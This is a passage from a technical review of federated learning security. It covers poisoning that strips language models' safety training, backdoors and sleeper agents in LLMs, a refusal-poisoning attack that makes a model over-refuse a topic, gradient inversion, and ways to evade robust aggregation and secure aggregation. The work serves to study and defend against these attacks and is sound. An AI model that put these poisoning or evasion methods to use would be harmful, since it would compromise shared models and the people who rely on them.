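The results are among the best reported for any defence. The team tested FoundationFL on six datasets against 12 attacks, usually with 20% of clients malicious. On CIFAR-10, the Trim attack raised the trimmed mean's error rate from 25% to 79%. With the extra copies, the error rate under attack was 25%, compared with 22% for plain averaging without an attack. The success rate of a backdoor attack with enlarged updates fell from 96% to 2%. On MNIST, the error rate stayed at or below 12% with up to 45% of clients malicious, but at 50% it reached 64% in one case. FoundationFL also worked with 1,000 clients when 30% of them took part in each round.

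The way the server chooses which update to copy is a weak point. Suppose three honest clients send (0.1, 0.1), (0, 0) and (−0.1, −0.1), and an attacker sends (10, −10). Then $x_{\max}$ is (10, 0.1) and $x_{\min}$ is (−0.1, −10). The attacker's update is 10.1 away from both, while no honest update scores above about 10.0. An update that is very high in one coordinate and very low in another is far from both vectors, so the server copies the attacker's update.

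This seems to happen in practice too. When the team updated the MNIST model with the chosen update alone, the error rate rose from 8% to 91% under two of the seven attacks. The median or trimmed mean then has to compensate for the server's mistake. With 100 clients, 20 attackers and 50 copies of a malicious update, 70 of the 150 values come from the attacker. The median can still withstand that, but with 25 attackers the malicious values would make up half the total. FoundationFL did well with many more attackers than this, so the attacks in those tests evidently didn't exploit the weakness. Two of the 12 attacks are called adaptive, but both come from *A Little Is Enough*, which appeared six years before FoundationFL, so neither was designed to get a malicious update copied.

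FoundationFL's convergence proofs don't cover the actual system, because they assume that the server makes the extra updates from a clean dataset, which the system doesn't have. The main MNIST and Fashion-MNIST tests also used the grouping method that Khan and colleagues found easier to defend. However, FoundationFL kept the error rate at or below 11% in a harder MNIST test where each client had only four of the ten digits.

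### Attackers who know the defence

An attack can do much more damage when the attacker knows how the defence works. In Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues' tests on MNIST, Krum's error rate was 10% or 11% under six attacks, about the same as without an attack, but 90% under a seventh, which Fang, Cao and colleagues had designed for Krum. FLDetector failed for a similar reason, as the attacker could work out the server's prediction and stay close to it. Any defence that accepts or rejects clients by a test they can calculate themselves is vulnerable to this.

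Defences that limit every client's influence lose less of their effectiveness when attackers know about them. Clipping largely stopped Sun and colleagues' backdoor on common inputs even though the attacker knew the limit. FLTrust's rescaling also works whether or not the attacker knows about it. But none of the 15 attacks in *SoK* was designed against FLTrust or FLAME, so the high rankings of these two defences apply to attackers who haven't studied them.

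The most promising defences probably combine such a limit with something the attacker can't tamper with, such as clean data at the server or clients known to be honest. A consortium of hospitals could provide either. A company that trains on phones could enrol its own test devices, but the data on those devices might differ a lot from its users' data.

### Where the re-tests disagree

Random noise, which Khan and colleagues call a naive attack, was the most damaging general attack on CIFAR-10 in *SoK*. It reduced average accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3%, while the small-shift attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced it only to 70.1%. These averages cover all the defences, including several that random noise easily defeats. Random noise does very little against a robust rule. In Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues' tests, the trimmed mean's error rate on MNIST was 6% with or without it. *SoK* also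 used the small-shift attack's original formula for the size of the shift, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues found too cautious for CIFAR-10.

Two re-tests of the trimmed mean itself on MNIST gave different results. It lost less than 1% of its accuracy in Khan and colleagues' test with Federated Averaging, but its error rate rose from 6% to 27% in Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues' test. The second team trained for 2,000 rounds, so the difference is probably another effect of slow training.

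A larger disagreement is over whether published tests make federated learning look too safe or too dangerous. Khan and colleagues mostly find that weak tests make defences look better than they are. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, re-ran attacks under more realistic conditions and concluded that the usual tests exaggerate the threat. Many papers assume that a fixed number of attackers take part in every round, although real servers choose clients at random. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a server picks 10 of 100 clients, an attacker would have to control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting four or more into a round.

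When clients were selected at random and differed in data, speed and connection, the attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several lost much of their effect, or damaged the model's ordinary accuracy, which would make them easier to notice. Chen and colleagues also object to attacks that require every honest client's update, because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest client and might then miss the deadline.

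Both criticisms can be right, because researchers can overestimate a defence by testing it against a weak attack, or overestimate an attack by giving the attacker unrealistic access. Chen and colleagues' objections apply mainly to federated learning on phones, because the members of a hospital consortium usually all take part in every round.

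## Experiments: federated fine-tuning of language models

Most of the tests so far used small image classifiers, which clients can train from scratch. Federations that work with language models usually start from a model already trained on a huge amount of text. Clients only fine-tune it, training it further on a much smaller set of examples. In instruction tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer. Developers also use this stage to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which gives malicious clients a new target.

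### Adapters instead of whole models

A model with 7 billion parameters is too large to send back and forth in every round. Clients therefore usually train an adapter, a small addition to the model, by a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If $W_0$ is one of the model's weight matrices, the fine-tuned model uses

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ is a tall, narrow matrix and $A$ a short, wide one. $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, and $r$, the rank, is a small number such as 8 or 32. Training changes $A$ and $B$ but never $W_0$. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, count about 17 million trainable parameters at rank 32, or 0.25% of the model.

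Each round then works as usual, except that the server and clients exchange only $A$ and $B$. Every client still needs a copy of the full model to train them. A hospital or a bank can realistically run one, but the models in Google's newest federated system for phones are much smaller.

### Averaging the factors is not averaging the updates

A client's real update is the product $BA$, so the server should average the products. But each product is as large as the original matrix, and as *Task-agnostic Low-rank Residual Adaptation for Efficient Federated Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out, sending it would lose the saving that LoRA was meant to provide. Many systems therefore average the two factors separately. *PreLort* (2026) shows why the result is different. For two clients with equal weight, multiplying the averaged factors gives

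$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\right).$$

The last two terms combine one client's $B$ with the other's $A$, which neither client trained. The true average exceeds this result by

$$\frac{1}{4}(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2),$$

so the error disappears if the clients agree on either factor.

Suppose each factor is a single number. One client sends $B=1$ and $A=1$, and the other sends $B=-1$ and $A=-1$. Each client's update, $BA$, is 1, but the averages of $B$ and $A$ are both zero, so the combined update is zero too. Real clients start each round from the same factors, and their factors rarely differ this much by the end. However, *CFLoRA* (2026) finds that the error compounds over rounds, and *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) gives a lower bound for it.

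One remedy, FFA-LoRA, keeps $A$ at its initial value and trains only $B$. Because all clients then have the same $A$, averaging $B$ is exact. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) describes another remedy, FLoRA, which stacks the clients' adapters and compresses the result. Stacking makes the messages larger.

The mismatch also weakens the guarantees of robust rules. Suppose five clients each send two numbers, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the update. Two send $B=1$ and $A=4$, two send $B=4$ and $A=1$, and the fifth sends $B=4$ and $A=4$. The first four updates are all 4, so the median of the five products is 4. But the medians of $B$ and $A$ are also both 4, and multiplying them gives an update of 16. The median keeps each factor within the range of the honest values, but not their product. If Krum compares factors,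 it treats (1, 4) and (4, 1) as far apart although they have the same effect. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can exploit this weakness when a server checks each factor but not the product. A server can prevent this by freezing $A$ or by multiplying the factors before checking them.

### Clients that undo safety training

A client can do harm without manipulating its adapter. In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) simulated ten clients fine-tuning Llama 2. Seven trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, and three trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. Each client had 500 examples, and the server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds. The malicious clients followed the training procedure exactly, so the attack was purely data poisoning. Training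 started from the pretrained version of Llama 2, so the model had to learn to refuse from the honest clients' data.

The team then sent the finished model harmful requests and used a classifier to judge its answers. The share of safe answers fell from 66% without an attack to 26% with one. The model's helpfulness score on ordinary questions hardly changed (4.19 without the attack, 4.14 with it), so an operator who measured only helpfulness would not have noticed the attack. Attackers can also have another language model write the harmful examples instead of finding them. When the team did this, the share of safe answers fell to 11%.

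In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The share of safe answers fell from 76% to 21% when 20% of clients were malicious, and to 8% when 50% were. They saw the same trend in Qwen2.5, a Chinese model with 7 billion parameters.

Robust aggregation made little difference in either study. The table gives the share of safe answers when 30% of clients were malicious, with the same sources of honest and harmful examples in both columns:

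| Aggregation | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 66.2% | 75.8% |
| Plain averaging | 26.0% | 14.8% |
| Median | 23.9% | Not tested |
| Trimmed mean | 26.4% | 11.4% |
| Krum (Llama 2) or Multi-Krum (Llama 3.1) | 27.9% | 20.6% |
| DnC | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| FoolsGold | 25.0% | 18.1% |
| FLAME | Not tested | 18.5% |

These tests may have been harder for the rules than a real consortium would be, because only three clients took part in each round. Two or more of the three were malicious in about 18% of rounds, and no rule that relies on an honest majority can work in those rounds. Krum's guarantee requires at least five clients to tolerate one attacker, so it never applied in a round with an attacker. The rules would have a better chance in a consortium where all ten members took part in every round.

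Malicious clients can also do the opposite and make the shared model refuse to discuss a chosen topic. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), they did this by training on refusals about that topic, and more malicious clients produced more refusals. A safety test would probably miss this attack because a refusal usually counts as a safe answer.

Attacks don't always need harmful text either. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on central fine-tuning services in which ten harmless questions and answers substantially weakened the safety training of small models. An on-device filter for harmful content would let these examples through.

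### Whether the updates give attackers away

Ye and colleagues think the robust rules failed because honest and malicious clients teach the model much the same thing. Both train it to answer directly and in detail, though malicious clients use harmful requests instead of ordinary ones. In a further test, four of ten clients were malicious and the honest ones had three different kinds of data. The updates did not cluster by similarity, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest clients.

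Tao and colleagues found that the updates do contain a usable signal, but only for a server that knows what to look for. Before training begins, their server simulates honest and malicious clients and trains a simple classifier, or probe, on the resulting adapter changes. The probe takes the change in the $B$ matrices of the model's first layer, flattens it into a vector $x$, scales it to length 1 and computes

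$$s = \sigma(a^\top x + c),$$

where $a$ and $c$ are learned and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the client is malicious. The server then gives suspicious clients less weight. With 30% of clients malicious, the best version of this defence raised safe answers on Llama 3.1 from 15% to 77%, slightly above the figure without an attack.

The two findings are compatible. Krum and FoolsGold compare updates without any examples of an attack, so they miss a small but consistent difference among millions of parameters. A probe trained on labelled examples can learn which parameters matter. But the probe learned from other samples of the datasets the simulated clients used, and real attackers won't give the server samples. The server must also know the random starting values of the clients' adapters and train a new probe for each base model.

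The probe becomes less accurate as the shared model changes. Two versions of the defence therefore fix each client's score after 20 rounds, so a client that behaved well until then would keep its good score even if it misbehaved later. The best version avoids this by having each client train a second adapter from a fixed starting point, just for the probe to examine. A client whose only problem is bad data can't cheat this test, but one that controls its software could train the second adapter on clean data.

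FedGraph, a defence by Chen, Xu and colleagues, is based on the same assumption as FoolsGold, that malicious clients resemble one another more than honest ones do. It links any two clients whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8. It then describes each client by its position in the resulting network, such as how many neighbours it has and how often it connects other clients, and excludes those outside the majority group.

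The team tested backdoors on three models with about 7 billion parameters. All ten clients took part in each of 20 rounds, and up to four were malicious. In one set of tests, a trigger made Llama 2 write negative answers:

| Defence | Malicious clients caught | Honest clients wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 8% to 31%, depending on the backdoor | 50% |
| FreqFed | 1% to 45% | 52% |
| FedGraph | 93% to 100% | 2% |

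FreqFed looks for suspicious frequency patterns in the updates. FLAME left attackers with a larger share of the remaining clients than no defence would have. If it excludes half of six honest clients and about a fifth of four malicious ones, the attackers' share rises from 40% to just over 50%. With the geometric median, attacks still succeeded between 47% and 91% of the time. Strong noise for differential privacy blocked all of them, but the model then wrote nonsense.

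FedGraph's results call for some caution. When the honest clients' data differed greatly, it caught only 56% of attackers using one of the backdoors. It might also miss a lone attacker, who would have no accomplices to resemble. The models themselves performed poorly. The one trained with FedGraph had a perplexity of 353 and the one trained with plain averaging had a perplexity above 250,000, while an undamaged model of this size usually scores below 100 on ordinary text. Something in the training setup besides the attacks may have damaged them.

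A server can also repair the model without identifying the malicious clients. After the last round, Ye and colleagues had the server fine-tune the damaged Llama 2 on 1,000 examples of good behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests. With examples from an outside language model, safe answers rose from 26% to 84%, above the 66% without an attack, and helpfulness did not suffer. When the damaged model generated the examples itself, safe answers rose to 73%. This is the most practical defence of the group because it works whichever clients were malicious. But the server can test for this fault, and the same repair may not work on a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

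### Poisoned examples on honest clients

The studies above assume that a few malicious clients hold the bad data. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) assumes that every client is honest but some have collected poisoned examples from public sources. Ten clients fine-tuned Llama 2 or Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters, to answer factual questions. The trigger was either a rare string of letters or the ordinary word "Firstly".

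When Zhao and colleagues poisoned 2% of every client's examples, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time, and from 6% about 95% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly fell. Concentrating the poison made it less effective. When they poisoned 10% of one client's examples, which was 1% of all the data, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. With four such clients, it worked more than 60% of the time, but this took twice as much poison in total as the 2% test. In Farhadkhani and colleagues' theory, concentrated poisoning is the greater danger when clients differ, but the theory concerns overall error, and Zhao and colleagues mainly tested clients with similar data.

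Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor's success close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but failed beyond that point because the poisoned updates had become the normal ones. FoundationFL gave little protection even when only a minority of clients had poisoned data. FreqFed worked here but failed in Chen, Xu and colleagues' tests, probably because of the clients' data. Poisoned clients are much easier to tell apart from honest ones when the honest clients have similar data.

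On-device preprocessing suits honest clients with contaminated data, because they will run the filter. In *ProtegoFed* (2026), clients look for groups of unusual examples in their own data, and the server compares summaries of these groups to correct errors by clients whose data are mostly poisoned. The method found more than 96% of the poisoned examples at several levels of difference between clients. Filtering for toxic content is harder on small devices. *FedDetox* (2026), which addresses clients that unknowingly hold toxic data, notes that the large models developers use as safety filters need too much memory and time for such devices.

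### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

In Souly and colleagues' experiments in central training, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every model size. The team trained 72 models, including some on half or double the usual amount of text for their size. Their findings call into question whether a large federation with few malicious clients is fairly safe, as the percentages used in all the results above suggest.

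The fine-tuning tests by Souly and colleagues are closer to what federations do. With Llama 3.1, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. This is likely because clean examples don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them doesn't teach the model to ignore it.

Label flipping is different because correctly labeled examples contradict the false labels. In *Federated Art Chase* (2026), which fine-tunes image models, the success of label flipping depended on the share of the attacked class that had false labels, not on the fraction of malicious clients. When one client in ten was malicious, it held only 31 of the 1,381 training images in that class.

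If a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage, compromising a tiny fraction of phones may be enough to plant one. Suppose a million phones hold 100 examples each. Then 250 poisoned examples are 0.00025% of the data, and three phones could hold them all. Adding another million honest phones would halve the percentage without making the attack any harder.

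But results from central training carry over only in part. Souly and colleagues scattered the poisoned documents at random, which spread them across many training steps. When each poisoned step contained more of these documents, the attack needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of sequential steps on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. Three phones holding poisoned examples might take part once each, or never, so the model would take very few such steps. If 250 phones held one poisoned example each, the schedule would be closer to that of the original experiment. With 1,000 phones in each of 1,000 rounds, each phone would take part about once, and poisoned examples would appear in around 22% of the rounds.

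The server can also clip updates or use a robust aggregation rule, neither of which was part of the central experiments. But a malicious client can train on the same examples repeatedly and enlarge its update. None of the federated studies described here kept the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean clients. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, for instance, the number and percentage of poisoned examples rose together, so the results can't show which one mattered.

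The central result covers only simple behaviours, such as writing gibberish, switching languages or obeying harmful requests. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training. An operator can reasonably conclude that a low percentage of malicious clients doesn't rule out a backdoor, but not that 250 bad examples are enough to plant one in every federation.

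### Contamination in the base model

Even if every client is honest, the fine-tuned model can keep the faults of the model it started from. Developers usually pretrain that starting model centrally on web text, which includes contaminated data. On-device filters can't remove this contamination because they run after pretraining. Robust aggregation doesn't help either, because every client starts from the same contaminated model and no update stands out.

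LoRA may even help preserve a planted backdoor, since training never changes the original parameters. An adapter could counteract the backdoor, but honest clients' examples are unlikely to contain the trigger, so training is unlikely to produce such an adapter. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in earlier experiments by the AI company Anthropic. A repair like Ye and colleagues' might therefore restore the model's ordinary refusals but leave the backdoor in place.

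An attacker can also tamper with a finished model. *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (Microsoft, November 2026) reported that editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable model into a sleeper agent (a model with a backdoor). *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to malicious code running on a victim's computer. If an operator downloads a tampered checkpoint and starts federated training from it, every client receives it in the first round.

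The base model is the only component that the operator can inspect in full without seeing any client's data. Microsoft found that AI agents built on the most advanced models can detect suspicious edits to a model's weights. A backdoor learned from poisoned web pages may be harder to find this way, because nobody edited particular neurons and the change may be spread across many parameters.

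## Experiments and protocols: what updates reveal, and what hiding them costs

Federated learning updates can reveal private data, though people often assume that keeping raw data on the client prevents this. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks that recover private data from updates, so its statement that updates "do not reflect private or personal information about the users" can't be true in general. How much an update reveals depends on the model, how much data went into the update and whether the server is honest.

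### How an update can contain its training data

For some layers of a neural network, recovering the input takes only a division. A fully connected layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. If $e_i$ is the error signal at output $i$, the gradients for that output are

$$\nabla_{W_i}\mathcal{L} = e_i\,x \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i} = e_i .$$

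Suppose a client trains on the single record (3, 5) and the error signal is 0.2. The client sends (0.6, 1.0) for the weights and 0.2 for the bias, and the server divides the weight values by the bias value to get (3, 5). If the client averages over two records, the server gets only a weighted mixture of them.

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) point out in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that a language model's update also reveals which words the client used, though not their order. This is because the model's first layer stores a row of numbers for each word, and training changes only the rows for words in the client's text.

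When no such shortcut exists, an attacker can search for the data. This is called gradient inversion, and it is possible because the server knows the shared model. Zhu and colleagues' version has four steps:

1. Start with a random input $x'$ and a random label $y'$.
2. Compute the gradient that the shared model produces on them.
3. Measure how far this gradient is from the one the client sent.
4. Adjust $x'$ and $y'$ to reduce the distance, and repeat from step 2.

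In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\arg\min_{x',\,y'} \lVert \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(x',y') - g \rVert^2 ,$$

where $g$ is the client's gradient. Zhu and colleagues recovered small images almost exactly, and sentences with only a few wrong words. However, they attacked untrained networks and altered their image model to make the search easier. Adding enough noise to the gradients stopped the attack but cut accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, from 76.3% to 45.3%.

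A year later, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues attacked a trained 152-layer network in *Inverting Gradients* (2020). They matched only the direction of the gradient, because its length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, and favoured images without pixel noise. Results varied widely between photographs. Two of a fish came out clearly, while one of a black swan revealed almost nothing. When a client averaged the gradients of 100 images, most were unrecognisable but a few were still easy to identify, so averaging doesn't guarantee protection for any particular image. The team also recovered a single image after 100 local training steps, though on an untrained network.

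### A dishonest server

Both attacks assume an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but studies what it receives. A dishonest server can also change the model to make it leak more. *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) adds a layer to the front of the network. Every row of the layer measures the same property of an image, such as brightness, but responds only above its own threshold.

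Suppose a client trains on three photographs with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the rows' thresholds are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The first row's gradient mixes all three photographs, and the second row's mixes only the two brighter ones. If each photograph contributes equally to every row it activates, subtracting the second gradient from the first leaves only the darkest photograph, which the server can then recover exactly by division. Photographs whose brightness falls between the same two thresholds stay mixed.

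Fowl and colleagues calculated that with 156 rows in the extra layer, a server could expect to recover more than half of a batch of 64 images perfectly. The best earlier attack they cite recovered 28% of a batch of 48, and only approximately. But for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the extra layer needs about 23 million parameters, roughly twice as many as the whole ResNet-18 network the team attached it to.

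A client could notice such a layer, which is why Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, consider these attacks impractical. However, Fowl and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that a server could shuffle the rows and add decoys, so that even someone who inspected the parameters by hand might miss the change. Most phone owners will never check a model's design or its parameters. Software that compares each incoming model with an agreed design would catch an added layer, but not an attack on a model that already has a large fully connected layer, because the server then needs to change only the parameters.

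### Realistic batches and several local steps

Guo and colleagues also tested honest-but-curious servers. Larger batches, sharper images, deeper networks and more training all made the reconstructed images less accurate. Recovering one image from a ResNet-50 was harder than recovering 64 from a ResNet-18.

Clients in a real federation usually take several training steps before they report, so the server sees only the total change. The table shows the similarity between reconstructed and original images on CIFAR-100, where 1 is a perfect copy:

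| Local training | Server knows the client's settings | Server guesses them | Server treats the update as one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass, batches of 8 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 5 passes, batches of 8 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 5 passes, batches of 16 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that Federated Averaging itself resists gradient inversion, because even the best of these results are poor. But a server that knows the training settings reconstructs images at least as well after five passes as after one, and in most federations the server knows them because it sends out the training program. Small images and the weak protection from extra passes leave some room for a better attack.

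Good-looking reconstructions can also be misleading, because they may come from the attacker's image generator rather than the client's data. One attack in the comparison uses a generator that the attacker has trained in advance. When Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise, the attack still produced plausible pictures as long as it had the label.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough case that the threat is limited, in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. They gave the attacker a single image per update and the correct label, then tested five modern image classifiers at full resolution. Only Swin-T leaked a partly recognisable picture. Leakage also depended heavily on small design choices. A ResNet-18 leaked recognisable images when it normalised its signals before each convolution, but not when it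 normalised them afterwards. The attack also failed against three object detectors under normal training.

Valadi and colleagues call reconstruction "improbable" in modern systems, but only for an honest-but-curious server without a learned model of what the client's images look like. They cite GradViT, an attack that uses such a model and reconstructs full-size images. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested image models fine-tuned with small adapters, with 16 images per client and two to eight local steps. Most attacks did worse than they did against a single step, but one improved as the number of steps grew. The test used small images, and Guo and colleagues had also found that attacks on adapters work at low resolution but fail at high resolution. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) adds that attackers can combine leaks from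 many rounds, which a test of one update doesn't measure.

These uncertainties have affected real projects. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The country's privacy regulator concluded that model weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project. The model used tables of patient data, so later results on images don't show whether the regulator was right. The European Union briefing advises operators not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous, which seems sensible while the evidence is so uneven.

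### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the clients' updates to compute their average. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a protocol, designed at Google, that reveals only this sum. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel in the total.

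Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 100, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as on a three-digit counter. A and B agree on the mask 620, A and C on 150, and B and C on 845.

| Client | Calculation | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 620 + 150 | 773 |
| B | 5 − 620 + 845 | 230 |
| C | 100 − 150 − 845 | 105 |
| Total | | 108 |

The three values add up to 1,108, which wraps around to 108. Individually, the values look random, so they do not reveal to the server that A holds 3 or that C holds 100.

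A real update has millions of parameters, so exchanging a mask for each one with every other client would take too much data. Instead, each pair of clients agrees on a short secret and uses it to generate all its masks. Phones also drop out. If B drops out after agreeing on its masks, A and C send 773 and 105, which add up to 878 instead of 103. To prepare for this, each client splits its secret key among the others so that any sufficiently large group can rebuild it. The server collects enough pieces of B's key to recover the masks 620 and 845, then computes 878 − 620 + 845 = 1,103, which wraps around to 103.

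This creates a new problem if B was only slow. When its 230 arrives, the server already knows B's masks and can remove them by calculating 230 + 620 − 845 = 5. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and splits the secret for that mask among the others too. For any one client, the others help the server remove either the pairwise masks or the private mask, but never both.

The extra traffic is modest. With 1,024 clients and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Dropouts add the most computation. With 1,000 clients and only 100,000 numbers per update, the server needed about 5 seconds when everyone stayed and almost 7 minutes when 30% dropped out. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding masks after dropouts as a major obstacle to larger federations.

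A dishonest server can get around even a perfect version of the protocol. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack in which the server sends the normal model to C and sends A and B sabotaged models that always produce an update of zero. The secure sum is then 0 + 0 + 100 = 100, which is C's update. The attack works with any number of clients, because the server can send sabotaged models to all but one. Clients could prevent it by checking that they all received the same model before sending their updates.

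### A sum hides the attacker too

If C is malicious, secure aggregation hides its update too. A server that received the individual updates 3, 5 and 100 could take the median, which is 5, or clip every update to 10 and get a total of 18. A server that receives only the sum, 108, can do neither, and the same total could have come from three clients that each sent 36. Krum, FLTrust, FLAME and FLDetector all examine individual updates, so none of them works on the sum alone. *SAFELearning* (2021) describes the same conflict, in which an attacker can submit any parameters because the protocol conceals them.

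Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that their protocol protects honest clients' privacy but does not check that anyone's input is reasonable. They expected to notice obviously broken results and rerun the round with other clients, but warned that a client could do something subtler, such as doubling its true values.

One compromise is to run secure aggregation separately in small groups and apply a robust rule to the group totals. This amounts to bucketing with encryption, and it has the same weakness. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server forms random groups of ten, about two thirds of the groups will contain an attacker, so even the median of the totals is unsafe. Smaller groups would contain fewer attackers, but each client's update would be combined with fewer others, which gives it less privacy. Alternatively, trusted hardware at the server can inspect the updates without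 showing them to the operator, if clients trust the hardware.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A client can use one to prove that its update is below a size limit while keeping the update secret. Bonawitz and colleagues considered this in 2017 but estimated that a single such proof would take more resources than their entire protocol. Later systems made it practical for models of moderate size.

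*RoFL* (2021) starts with a commitment, which fixes a number without revealing it. For one parameter $x$ and a random number $r$, the client sends

$$C = g^{x} h^{r},$$

where $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them, so the product for A, B and C is a commitment to 108. The server can therefore check that the clients' hidden values match the sum it received.

Each client then proves that its number lies in the permitted range, for example by writing it in binary and proving that every digit is 0 or 1. Four binary digits can represent only 0 to 15, so A and B can prove that 3 and 5 fit, but C can't prove it for 100, which needs seven digits. The server rejects C's update unless C sends a smaller one. *RoFL* can limit either each parameter or the length of the whole update. Limiting the length takes more computation, but it allows a few parameters to change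 a lot, as they often do in honest training.

The proofs are short. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), their size grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, though the time to create and check them grows linearly. The commitments take more space. *RoFL* needs two elements per parameter, typically 32 bytes each, so a model with a million parameters requires about 64 MB per client per round, compared with 2 MB for the plain update in 16-bit numbers.

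EIFFeL (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) lets the operator choose any public test, including a comparison with a reference update as in FLTrust. Clients split their updates into secret pieces and jointly check one another's proofs. No single client sees another's update, but traffic grows with the number of clients. ACORN (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2022) uses size limits instead, adding them to a faster form of secure aggregation.

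### Two servers instead of one

Proofs become much cheaper if clients can rely on two servers not to collude. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh introduced this approach to private statistics in 2017 with a system called Prio. Each client splits its number into two random shares and sends one to each server:

| Client | Number | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 441 | 562 |
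| B | 5 | 870 | 135 |
| C | 100 | 316 | 784 |
| Total, wrapping at 1,000 | 108 | 627 | 481 |

Neither server learns anything from its own column, but together the totals give 627 + 481 = 1,108, which becomes 108 after dropping the thousand. The client also sends each server a share of a proof that its number is valid. The servers check the proof by exchanging a few short messages, without combining the shares. ELSA, which Rathee, Shen and colleagues published in 2023, adapts the idea to federated learning and limits the length of each update. Clients save the servers time by doing some of the preparatory cryptography, and the servers check it.

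| System | What a client proves | Cost or speed its designers report | Condition for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoFL* | Each parameter, or the whole update, is within a limit | Proving time proportional to the number of parameters | Server colludes with few clients |
| EIFFeL | The update passes any public test | 2.4 seconds per round for an MNIST model with 100 clients | Server colludes with few clients |
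| ACORN | The update is within a size limit | Under 80 seconds of computing per client for 250,000 16-bit numbers; about 10% more traffic than without proofs | Server colludes with few clients |
| Prio | The value passes a public test | About 100 times faster than conventional zero-knowledge proofs | At least one server is honest |
| ELSA | The update's length is within a limit | Up to 305 times faster than *RoFL* and 8 times faster than Prio | At least one server is honest |

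The figures come from different models and machines, so they can't be used to rank all five systems, but they do show that size still matters. The adapter that Chen, Xu and colleagues counted for Llama 2 has about 17 million parameters, 68 times as many as in ACORN's test. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, each client would need about an hour and a half per round.

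Using two servers is faster but harder to organise, because a company that runs both can combine the shares and read every update. A consortium of hospitals could ask a university to run the second server, while a phone company would have to find an outside organisation that its users trust.

### Why a bounded update can still carry a backdoor

A limit on length restricts how far an update moves the model but not in which direction. Suppose the limit is 2 and an honest update would be (1, 0). An attacker adds a backdoor in the second parameter and sends (1, 1), which has a length of about 1.4. Its proof is valid because the update is within the limit. Averaged over 100 clients, the attack moves the second parameter by 0.01 per round, but over 50 rounds this adds up to 0.5 unless honest training reverses it.

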